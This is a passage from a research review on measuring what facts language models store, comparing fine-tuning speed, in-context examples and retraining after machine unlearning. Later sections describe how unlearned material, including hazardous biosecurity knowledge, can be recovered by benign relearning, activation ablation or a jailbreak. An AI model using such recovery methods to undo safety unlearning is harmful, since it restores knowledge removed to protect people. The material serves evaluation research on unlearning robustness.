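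| Training facts | WeaklyKnown, at peak | WeaklyKnown, 50 epochs | Unknown, at peak | Unknown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 12.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 8.6 | 17.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 6.5 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 14.1 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The models got between 0.4% and 3.2% of the 3,462 Unknown questions right. The 3.2% may partly reflect guessing, because it comes from the model that had trained longest on Unknown facts, whose accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had dropped from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that SLiCK mislabels at most 3% of facts as Unknown.

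That conclusion follows only if training on other facts would have led the model to recall nearly every mislabelled fact, and the WeaklyKnown columns make this hard to believe. The original model had answered each of those questions correctly at least once, yet the fine-tuned models still got 83 to 94% of them wrong. With the natural mixture at its peak, the model answered 1.8% of the Unknown questions and 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown ones correctly. If it recalled stored facts among the Unknown ones at the same rate as WeaklyKnown facts, about 13% of the Unknown facts would have been stored. The same division gives 5 to 26% elsewhere in the table.

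This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, which would make the true share lower. But facts the model never got right in 170 attempts are presumably harder to elicit than WeaklyKnown ones, which would make it higher. The low scores are consistent with most of these facts being absent from the model, but they don't show that at most 3% are present.

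Fine-tuning can also make stored facts harder to retrieve. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on true but little-known facts lowered accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by 5 to 10%, and that models could answer incorrectly even when their weights stored the relevant fact.

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, trained three open models on only Unknown facts, which lowered their test accuracy. They then recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding one fixed direction to the activations in the middle layer, without changing the weights. A model fine-tuned on known facts also got 72 to 87% of the recovered facts right. Because the direction was the same for every question, it could not have supplied thousands of different answers, so the weights must still have held most of those facts.

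Training only on facts the model knows well teaches the format and adds nothing new, but it can make the model worse at recalling dormant facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on HighlyKnown facts alone, its accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts fell from 15–17% to 4–5%, whereas training on the mixture with Unknown facts left it at about 14%. They suggest that practice on easy facts reinforces a way of retrieving answers that doesn't work for the harder ones. This is a guess, and the held-out group had only about 190 facts. Still, the result means that accuracy on a careful held-out test could fall after fine-tuning even if the model stores many dormant facts.

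### Timing 800 identifiers

The most detailed timing data come from biomedicine. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the official identifiers of medical terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of signs and symptoms. The identifier for ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251. Knowing what ataxia is gives little help in guessing those seven digits, so a model is less likely to infer an identifier from related knowledge than it is to infer a birthplace or occupation.

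Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each of 800 terms at temperature 1 and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. A model drawing at random from the ontology's 18,961 concepts would get at least one right answer for only about 2 of the 800 terms. The researchers then trained low-rank adapters on all 800 terms for 20 epochs, with five phrasings of each question, and tested the model by greedy decoding after each epoch. The model answered 22 terms correctly before training and had learned 71.9% by the end.

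The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs to learn terms without it. It learned terms with latent knowledge fastest in epoch 2, at 21.1% of them per epoch, and the other terms fastest in epoch 4, at 9.7%. Among terms with latent knowledge, the model learned those with more correct samples faster. Terms for which at least a tenth of the samples had been correct took 1.0 epoch on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest.

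To separate latent knowledge from popularity, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fitted a Cox survival model. It estimates how much each property of a term multiplies the hazard, which here is the rate at which the language model learns the terms it has not learned yet. Latent knowledge multiplied this rate by 2.6 according to the paper's text and by 2.72 according to its table (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73). The number of disease annotations a term had in curated databases multiplied it by 2.42, and the frequency of the term's identifier in biomedical articles multiplied it by 1.44. The frequency of the term itself made no detectable difference.

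The paper calls latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking depends on the units. The hazard ratio of 2.72 compares terms that have latent knowledge with terms that don't, while the 2.42 is for an increase of one standard deviation in log annotation count. A term two standard deviations above another would have a hazard about 5.9 (2.42²) times as high. Popularity therefore matters at least as much over the range of terms in the study, and it also matters among terms with the same sampling result.

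The Cox model also assumes that each multiplier stays constant throughout training, but the paper's tests rejected this assumption, so it advises treating the multipliers as averages over the 20 epochs. In the learning curves, the model had learned almost all the terms with latent knowledge by epoch 10 and stopped gaining more, while it was still learning the others at epoch 20. The advantage of latent knowledge must therefore have been concentrated in the early epochs, which an average over all 20 doesn't show.

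In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, and tested it on others it never saw in training. Of the 379 it got wrong at the start, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point, half of them within three epochs. Nearly all the gains were among the 40 or so terms of which the model had latent knowledge. Their hazard of becoming correct was 13.67 times that of the rest, though the confidence interval was wide (4.39 to 42.59).

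In principle, gains on held-out terms are better evidence of storage than learning times are. But a term counted as a gain if the model got it right after any one of 20 epochs. Of the 43 gene terms the model had right at the start, it also got 24 wrong at least once, mostly ones it was not training on. Some of the 22 gains may therefore be near-ties between answers that came out right by chance for an epoch.

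### From a fast fit back to a stored fact

These results show how fast a model learns a fact it half knows. To work backwards from a fast fit to a half-known fact, Bayes' rule also needs the share of facts that were half-known at the start. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi do not give that share for the medical terms, but their percentages imply it. By epoch 20 the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge, 69.7% of those without, and 71.9% overall. If w is the share with latent knowledge,

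98.4w + 69.7(1 − w) = 71.9

which gives w = 0.077, or about 61 of the 800 terms. The average learning times lead to nearly the same share, about 7%. (The paper's discussion section has 100% and 60% in place of 98.4% and 69.7%. Those figures would put 30% of the terms in the group with latent knowledge, and the overall average learning time would then be about 9 epochs instead of the 10.8 that the paper reports.)

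By epoch 20, the model had learned about 60 terms with latent knowledge and about 515 without, so roughly 90% of the facts it had learned had shown no sign of prior knowledge. It had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Learning a fact within 20 epochs therefore raised the probability of latent knowledge from 8% to 10%.

Early learning is stronger evidence of latent knowledge. Terms with latent knowledge were learned fastest in epoch 2, at a rate of 21.1%, or about 13 terms per epoch. The other group's rate peaked later, at 9.7%, but that group is so much larger that this was about 72 terms per epoch. Terms with latent knowledge therefore made up at least 15% of those learned around epoch 2, and possibly much more. Their share was at most 15% around epoch 4 and close to zero after epoch 10. Learning a term in the first epoch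 or two is thus some evidence that the model had latent knowledge of it, but learning it later soon stops being evidence at all.

These percentages come from a set of obscure identifiers, very few of which the model half knew. If half the facts had been half-known, the same rates would put the share around epoch 2 at 69% or more. The number of epochs that counts as early would also change with the learning rate and batch size, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried only one of each.

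### Speed checked against sampling

There is a circularity in all of this. Each of these studies decides what the model already knew by sampling its answers, and sampling detects a fact only if the right answer already has a noticeable probability. If that probability is p, the chance of at least one hit in 50 samples is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

The chance of at least one hit is 92% for p = 0.05, 39% for p = 0.01 and 5% for p = 0.001, and it passes 50% at p = 0.014. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, "latent knowledge" therefore means roughly that the right identifier started with a probability above 1%. That head start could explain the faster learning by itself, and they offer it as the likely explanation. The graded effect also fits, since more hits mean a higher starting probability. None of these experiments compares stored and unstored facts whose answers start out equally likely.

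SLiCK draws more samples but at temperature 0.5, which squares the ratio between two token probabilities. A first token that is 8 times less likely than the most likely token at temperature 1 becomes 64 times less likely. An answer can therefore have a fair amount of probability at temperature 1 and still be labelled Unknown. The label also depends on the number of prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues labelled facts using fewer than ten prompts per question, the fine-tuned model answered more of the Unknown ones correctly.

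The experiments show that fitting speed agrees with sampling, which is a useful check on both. But fine-tuning would be worth the extra effort only if it revealed facts that sampling misses, and there are probably many of these. For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right. In about a sixth of those questions, the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained still ranked the right answer first. SLiCK would very probably classify such facts as Unknown, together with facts the model never encountered.

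If the model fits those facts quickly, they are among the fastest-learned facts in the Unknown group, and the published gap between Known and Unknown understates what speed can detect. If it fits them as slowly as new ones, measuring speed reveals little that sampling doesn't. The popularity effect in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's data doesn't settle the question. The model learned heavily annotated terms faster even when sampling results were the same, perhaps because it had stored their identifiers too weakly for 50 samples to find, or perhaps because a new number is easier to attach to a familiar term.

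A fairly simple experiment could decide between these possibilities. A researcher could take facts that the model never produces in 1,000 samples and group them using a measure that does not depend on sampling from the bare question, such as that classifier or Calderon and colleagues' test with the original passage. The researcher could then match the groups for starting probability and measure how long the model takes to learn each one.

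## Can a few examples in the prompt reveal a stored fact?

Fine-tuning changes the weights that the researcher wants to examine. When a model starts giving an answer that was in its fine-tuning data, fine-tuning may have added the fact or made the model use a fact it already stored. In-context examples avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged. If a model gives 1879 as Einstein's birth year after a prompt listing the birth years of other physicists, the year must come from a fact it already stored or from a guess.

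The prompt can make guessing easier, though, and models are good at using what it contains. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning a model on invented facts with placing the whole set in the prompt. The prompt often worked better on questions that required the model to reverse or combine the facts. Examples that bear on the answer, even indirectly, may therefore make it easier to guess when they are in the prompt than when they are in the training data.

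### What the examples convey

A few solved examples can help in several ways. They show the answer format, such as a bare year instead of a sentence. They can convey the relation: the number after "Einstein" might be the year of his birth, his death or his Nobel Prize, and "Feynman 1918" points to birth. They also reveal the range of likely answers, since a model that has just read 1918 and 1901 can expect another year from around that time. Knowing the format and the relation helps a model state what it has stored, but knowing the range also helps it guess what it has not. (The four examples in each SLiCK prompt could do all of this, so a fact labelled Unknown is one the model missed even with their help.)

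A prompt tuned to favor common answers can produce a high score even if the model stores no facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) reports a control in which researchers reset all the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, to random values, which erased any stored facts. With a prompt tuned on training data, this model still gave the right native language for 60.1% of people, and each correct answer was the most common language in that data. On capitals, where no single answer is right very often, it scored zero.

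Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess*, tested how examples in the prompt affect an intact BERT. Putting ten examples before each question, none of them containing the answer, raised precision from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then checked where the right answer ranked among candidates of the same type, such as cities. Its rank rose for 33% of questions, fell for 31% and stayed the same for 35%. The examples had taught BERT which type of answer to give but had hardly helped it pick the right one. BERT is much smaller than later models, so this may not hold for them, but ranking candidates of one type is still a good way to stop knowledge of the answer format from inflating the score.

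### A prompt with no question in it

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the question altogether. To test whether a model stores Einstein's birth year, they write other people's names, each followed by a birth year, and end with Einstein's name:

Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein

In general, for a relation r and a subject x, the prompt is

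σ(x, r) = x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

where each xᵢ is another subject and yᵢ its answer. Only spaces separate them. The model has to work out what links the pairs and then supply the matching answer for x. Leaving out the wording also removes accidental hints. Wu and colleagues point out that the prompt "x is elected y" had beaten "x has the position of y" in earlier work, perhaps because "elected" rules out answers such as professor.

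They score the result in two ways. In the open-ended test, the model continues the text for a fixed number of tokens and is marked correct if the right answer appears in them. In the multiple-choice test, they compare the right answer with 99 wrong ones taken from other facts of the same relation, and count the fact as known if the model gives the right answer the highest probability. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

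The table shows average accuracy for four open models on 12 relations, with 50 examples in each zero-prompt test. Earlier researchers wrote some of the comparison prompts by hand and mined others automatically from text.

| Prompt | Open-ended | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Mined from text | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Examples only | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The advantage of examples over human-written prompts shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the model only has to rank options, so much of it probably came from showing the answer format. The advantage over mined prompts barely changes, from 29 points to 28. Many of the mined prompts conveyed the relation badly. One that was meant to get the model to say what kind of thing the subject is was just the subject followed by the word "artist".

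These comparison prompts contained no examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues also tested the same examples with the prompts' wording between each subject and its answer. Separating them with only a space worked as well as the wording, and better for some models. The gains in the table therefore seem to come from the examples, not from leaving out the words.

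### Is the example curve a learning speed?

Wu and colleagues tested models on the birth years of 900 Nobel laureates, varying the number of examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with more examples and then levelled off. Models that ended up more accurate also needed fewer examples to reach 95% of their accuracy with 50. This looks similar to fine-tuning speed, with examples in place of training steps.

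These examples indicate which relation the prompt is about. They don't supply Einstein's birth year, since each one is about somebody else. In another prompt, with the single example "Albert Einstein 1879", Llama2-7B continued "Peter Grünberg" with 2007, the year he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. With four examples it gave 1939, his birth year. The model had apparently stored both facts, and the extra examples determined which one it gave.

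Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give a formula for such curves. They treat the model as a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over possible tasks and updates it after each example. In its simplest form, the expected probability of the next right answer after n examples is

[ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior weight on the right task and P₊ is the probability that this task gives to the right answers. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the wrong tasks, and K is how much the model gains from each example. As n grows, the result approaches P₊.

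Suppose the right relation starts with a prior of 0.01, wrong relations give the right answers a probability of 0.01, and K is 1. A model with P₊ = 0.85 gets within 5% of its ceiling after two examples, while a model that has stored the relation poorly, with P₊ = 0.05, needs five. The first model needs fewer because it already gives a high probability to the answers in the examples, so each one strongly confirms the relation. The curve can therefore show how well a model has stored a group of facts, but it doesn't measure how long any one of them takes to learn. The height at which the curve levels off is more direct evidence than how quickly it gets there. Arora and colleagues' formula predicted the later part of the curve better than three rivals did in small models, though a logistic curve fitted the full data slightly better, so the Bayesian account is plausible but not established.

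The idea that the model uses the examples to infer which relation the list follows does explain why some bad examples do more harm than others. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a prompt with 200 laureates and their birth years, and replaced 40 of the pairs. Using invented people and birth years as replacements hardly changed the model's probabilities for the real laureates, but using real laureates with wrong years sharply lowered the probabilities for the neighbouring laureates. An invented person's year is about equally unlikely under every relation, so it provides little evidence about which one the list follows. If the model has stored a laureate's birth year, a wrong year for that laureate is evidence that the list is not about birth years.

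The examples' answers matter much less when the prompt states the relation in words. Llama2-7B still gave 1939 for "Peter Grünberg was born in" after examples with wrong years or unknown authors, but it answered incorrectly when the prompt used the same kinds of examples without the words "was born in". This fits *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which reports that correct labels in the examples contributed little to the gains from in-context learning.

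### Recall or a good guess?

Examples of laureates' birth years narrow the range of likely birth years for another laureate. All the laureates up to 2022 were born within a span of about 180 years, so guessing evenly across that span gives each year a probability of 0.0056. The laureate's name may narrow the range further, since some first names suggest a country and a generation. If a name cut the range to 20 years, each year in it would have a probability of 0.05.

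Mistral-7B did far better than that, with its probability for the right year levelling off at an average of about 0.85. If the model never gives a guessed year a probability above 0.05, at least 84% of the answers must have come from something better than a guess. So the examples were almost certainly bringing out stored facts about when famous people were born.

High scores on other relations are weaker evidence of stored facts. The T-REx facts that Wu and colleagues used for their large comparison of models include people's native languages. Each language can appear only once among the 100 options, however many people speak it, so a model that always picked the most common one could score far above the 1% expected from random choice without storing anyone's native language. A model could also use people's names to guess their languages. The baseline for each relation should therefore be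 the score a model could get by guessing well.

Invented subjects with the same kind of name could provide that baseline, and Wu and colleagues have partly run this control. A model assigns a probability to every year in the prompt based on the text before it, so each example is also a test question. The invented people's birth years got probabilities close to zero. The prompt alone therefore didn't produce the high scores, but guessing from names could still have contributed to them. The invented names came from an online generator, and nothing suggests that the birth years fitted the names as they do for real people, so a model that guesses well from real names would have had no advantage on these.

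A stricter control would run the 100-option test on real people whom the model cannot have read about, matched to the laureates by country, field and period. Nobody seems to have published such a control. Until someone does, the zero-prompt scores are better read as upper estimates of how much stored knowledge the examples reveal, especially for relations with a few common answers.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

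Examples can also fail to reveal facts that a model has certainly stored. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer network on invented data about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. The words around each fact indicated which attribute it described. The network learned the facts, but when the prompt contained only subject–attribute pairs, like Wu and colleagues' strings, its accuracy was close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned it on such pairs for half the subjects, and it began to answer correctly for the other half. After that, its accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, as did the separation between its internal representations of different attributes.

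*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) explains how so little training can be enough. Its one-layer model stores the facts in a frozen layer, and fine-tuning changes only the attention. The model has to infer the relation from two example pairs and then look up the answer. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy because the model was learning one procedure that works for every stored fact. The training data made the task easier by including the name of the relation as an intermediate step.

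Large language models handle bare pairs much better than Vasudeva and colleagues' network did, presumably because their training text is full of lists and tables. But their recall can still depend heavily on the form of a request. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the same statements about invented countries' capitals. They had earlier trained both on other capitals, presented in five forms to one copy and only as statements to the other. Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. The first copy also answered correctly 97.7% of the time when given "- Capital of X:", a form new to both copies, but the second never did.

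The second copy still had the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar wording produces, accuracy on the same request rose from zero to 96.3%. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent. Earlier training on a similar form, "Capital of A: B", helped even when the training data paired every country with another country's capital. A model trained this way later got 64% of the new capitals right from "- Capital of X:", a form it had never been trained on.

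*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods for eliciting hidden abilities more generally. Fine-tuning ranks first because it was the only method that worked on the paper's hardest coding task. Prompting ranks next, and direct steering of a model's activations ranks last, on multiple-choice questions.

But fine-tuning sometimes hides facts that examples in the prompt bring back. Wu and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions nearly always scored lower on the zero-prompt test than their base models. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts. On new questions, the model trained on unknown facts scored 28%, while the one trained on known facts scored 40%. When the prompt included solved examples with written-out reasoning, the scores were 42% and 43%. Most of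 the missing answers were evidently still stored after the training, though the reasoning may have helped the model infer some of them. The researchers also reported results for whichever of three sets of examples worked best for the weaker model, which makes the recovery look larger.

None of these studies compares examples in the prompt with light fine-tuning on the same dormant facts in an ordinary pretrained model. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) come closest to the fine-tuning half of that comparison, but with invented facts. They first trained models on pairs such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless token, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions about half the pairs. After one epoch, the average probability of the right answer for the other half had risen from 0.18 to 0.79, while unrelated questions produced no such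 rise.

In one test with 100 invented authors, a model fine-tuned on a single fact for eight epochs answered about 75% of reworded questions correctly. Fine-tuning worked much better when the model had first trained on the facts for longer. After three epochs of this initial training, one epoch of fine-tuning on 50 of the facts brought accuracy on reworded questions to 35%. The same fine-tuning brought it to 89% after six epochs of initial training and to 98% after ten.

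## What does retraining show about facts a model was made to unlearn?

Researchers usually have no record of what an ordinary model once knew. With an unlearned model, they know that it could answer a question before the unlearning and can't answer it now. Retraining can help show whether the unlearning erased the fact from the weights or only stopped the model from stating it.

Most of the experiments use the unlearning methods introduced earlier, or variants of them. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Gradient difference also trains normally on text the model should keep:

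Loss = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain

where α sets how strongly the procedure protects the rest of the model's knowledge. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, replaces the first term with a penalty for agreeing with the unwanted text. RMU makes the activations of a few layers on unwanted text resemble random noise, and training on wrong answers uses one false statement for each wrong option of a multiple-choice question. All of these methods train the model until its outputs or activations look right, which doesn't guarantee that the weights have lost the fact.

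### Counting the steps

Relearning time began as a measure for image classifiers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, counts the epochs a classifier needs to relearn images after different forgetting methods. The same team's *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) treats relearning time as a proxy for the information left in the weights. It also reports that further training on only the remaining images did not remove that information.

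The 2019 experiments also show why failing a test is poor evidence of forgetting. In one of them, the original classifier recognised all 100 images that the researchers wanted it to forget. A classifier trained from scratch without those images still recognised 71% of them, because it had learned from similar ones. A method called hiding produced a classifier that got all 100 wrong, far more than it would have if it had simply forgotten the images.

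Deeb and Roger list Tarun and colleagues (2023) and Lynch and colleagues (2024) among those who later used relearning to evaluate unlearning. They identify the method's main weakness, which is that there is no reliable baseline to compare the number of steps against.

One remedy is to time a never-trained baseline as well. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a ratio of this kind called the Anamnesis Index:

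AIN = r_unlearned / r_never-trained

Each r is the number of epochs a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy. If the unlearned model takes 3 epochs and the baseline takes 12, the index is 0.25, which suggests that much of the information survived. An index near 1 suggests that the unlearning worked. One minus the index, 75% here, is Ebbinghaus's savings, except that it uses the baseline's learning time in place of the time the model itself first took.

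*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares relearning on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made Llama 2 models unlearn some of the authors, then trained the models on the same authors again. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models recovered the facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still did not match a model trained without those authors.

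A baseline is easy to get for invented facts, because any model that wasn't fine-tuned on them will do. For facts from pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain a second model without them. When researchers have no baseline and retrain a model on the facts they are testing, it may recover quickly only because they taught it the facts again. Lynch and colleagues, for instance, retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books after it had unlearned the series. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, object that those books contain direct answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

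In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues made Yi-6B unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained it on the same texts. Its accuracy on them was 78.9% before unlearning and, with one of the unlearning methods, 83.8% after retraining. Recovering stored knowledge can't raise accuracy above its original level, so the retraining must have added something. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning prepared the model to learn the texts better, but even then the gain above 78.9% is new learning.

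Very short retraining gives a model less chance to learn the facts anew. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists a single fine-tuning step among the ways researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge. How much a model could learn from one step depends on the size of the step and the contents of the batch, so leaving the answers out of the retraining data is a safer precaution than keeping the retraining short.

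### Leaving out the answer

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors in the TOFU dataset. To keep the tested facts out of the retraining data, they picked one book per author, reserved every question that mentioned it for the test, and retrained the model on some of the other questions. One test prompt began a list of an author's most famous books with "Promise by the Seine". The original model continued with "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned one with "Tensor Law". After retraining, the model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. The retraining data did not contain that title, and nobody could guess it from the name of another book, so the weights must have kept it.

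In a similar experiment, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter produced the name Hermione Granger again after retraining on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". In both experiments, retraining brought back the missing words in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, and in fewer after more unlearning. With the invented authors, the success rate fell once retraining went beyond 40 steps, so a researcher who tests only at the end of a long run can miss facts that were recoverable earlier.

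The researchers then tested a simpler case to see what recovery depends on. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on lists of common first names until it could recite them exactly. In some lists, the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times. They made the model unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the retraining text never included "Mark". The table shows how often, in percent, the model then completed the pair when given a new sequence of names ending in "Anthony".

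| Retraining | Pair had appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 steps | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

"Mark" came back sooner when the model had seen the pair more often in its original training. The speed of relearning therefore depended on how strongly the weights had stored the pair, even though the retraining never supplied the word "Mark". For a pair that had appeared only once, the result could mean either that the unlearning erased the pair or that it left a trace too weak for 17 steps to bring out.

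The retraining text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. Gibberish can't teach a model which name follows "Anthony", so its small effect suggests that almost any further training may undo some unlearning just by changing the weights.

### Shared topic or shared wording?

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of retraining texts with a benchmark called BLUR. It provides text at three levels of relevance to the forgotten material, and none of it answers the test questions. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes Harry himself, the middle text is about wizards and magic, and the least relevant is Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler based on Latin. The score is the share of the original model's answer that the new answer repeats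 in the same order. The table gives the results for models that unlearned through gradient ascent.

| Forgotten material | Before retraining | High relevance | Middle | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The paper concludes that the more relevant the retraining text is, the more it recovers, but the last row fits this poorly. The middle text in that row was about car brands, yet it worked almost as well as text about films and celebrities, and slightly better with NPO. The paper also describes an improvement in every case, but filler lowered the scores on famous people for all three unlearning methods compared.

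Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's texts differ in length. One epoch on a longer text involves more weight updates, so the most relevant text may have looked better partly because the models trained on it for longer. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score from any step, most of the differences disappeared. However, the best score can pick up chance fluctuations, so topic may still have some effect.

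They propose that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. To test this, they had a Llama 2 model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then gave it questions that describe an author and ask for the full name. They retrained it on either of two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where each was born. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about authors the model had not unlearned. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while retraining on questions about different authors recovered them after a few updates.

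The set about the same authors contained their full names, in answers such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", yet the model retrained on it still could not produce the name when given the birthplace. The set that worked never mentioned him, so the model could not have learned his name from it. A model might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" from the birthplace, but an answer counted only if it included the whole name. The retraining must therefore have restored access to names that the weights already stored.

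Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss on two parts of an answer. The stock phrase "The full name of the author is" occurs in many of the forgotten answers, while each name belongs to one author. During unlearning, the loss rose much more on the stock phrases than on the names. The model had mainly unlearned how to begin the answer, and retraining on answers about other people that used the same phrase restored that beginning. When they rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally, and retraining no longer recovered the names after 50 steps of unlearning. That could mean that the varied wording made the unlearning erase the names, or that questions in one fixed wording no longer elicited them.

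### When the whole model breaks down

Retraining can also restore accuracy when in-context examples barely help. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 unlearning requests in a row, and its accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to zero. Including five examples from those texts in the prompt raised it to 0.01%. Paraphrased prompts raised it to 0.03%, as did a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions. One round of retraining on the forgotten texts raised it to 78.2%.

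The examples' failure is weak evidence about what the weights stored. Xu and colleagues class this kind of forgetting as "catastrophic", meaning that accuracy also collapses on the texts the model should have kept. A model that can barely predict any text can hardly use five examples. It first needs its general abilities back, which requires changing the weights.

This also makes the retraining harder to interpret. The researchers varied the source and amount of the retraining text. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the forgotten texts, in percent, with the amount of retraining text given as a share of the forgotten texts' size.

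| Amount of retraining text | Forgotten texts | Texts the model should keep | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Retraining on unrelated texts brought accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and code back to 65.7%, though those texts can't have taught the model that material. Much of the 65.7% could be recovered general language ability, because predicting an abstract takes a command of scientific English as well as any memory of that abstract. A model that had never seen the abstracts and code would also have this general ability, so without its score we can't tell how much specific memory came back. An invented book title is a much better test, because general ability doesn't help a model produce it.

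Xu and colleagues also sort forgetting by whether retraining can reverse it. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting caused by a single unlearning request. After 100 requests using gradient ascent at a high learning rate, the model reached only 2.1% accuracy on the forgotten texts even when retrained on them, but its accuracy on everything else also stayed near zero. Forgetting that was both targeted and lasting was much rarer. In one promising case, accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while accuracy on the other texts fell less. However, that retraining used only texts the model was meant to keep, and the researchers call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible.

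A higher multiple-choice score after retraining can also come from repairing a damaged model rather than recovering the unlearned facts. A 2026 replication fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and tested them on biosecurity questions. An RMU version appears to have recovered knowledge, since its score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. A gradient difference version rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training may only have repaired a broken model.

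The replication also examined the text that models wrote to support the answers they recovered after an intervention removed one direction from their activations. In two RMU-type models, only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. The others came with text that was contradictory or incoherent, or that did not support the choice. These other recoveries were not necessarily false, because the reasoning supported the answer in only 60 to 63% of cases even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. The samples were small, and part of the incoherence evidently came from the general damage that unlearning had done to the models.

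A wrong multiple-choice answer is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the model lost the knowledge, that the options merely changed order in its ranking, or that the model can no longer write coherent text, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out. Whether a fact seems to return can also depend on the type of test. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice answers of a model that had undergone RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences.

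### Training on some facts and testing on others

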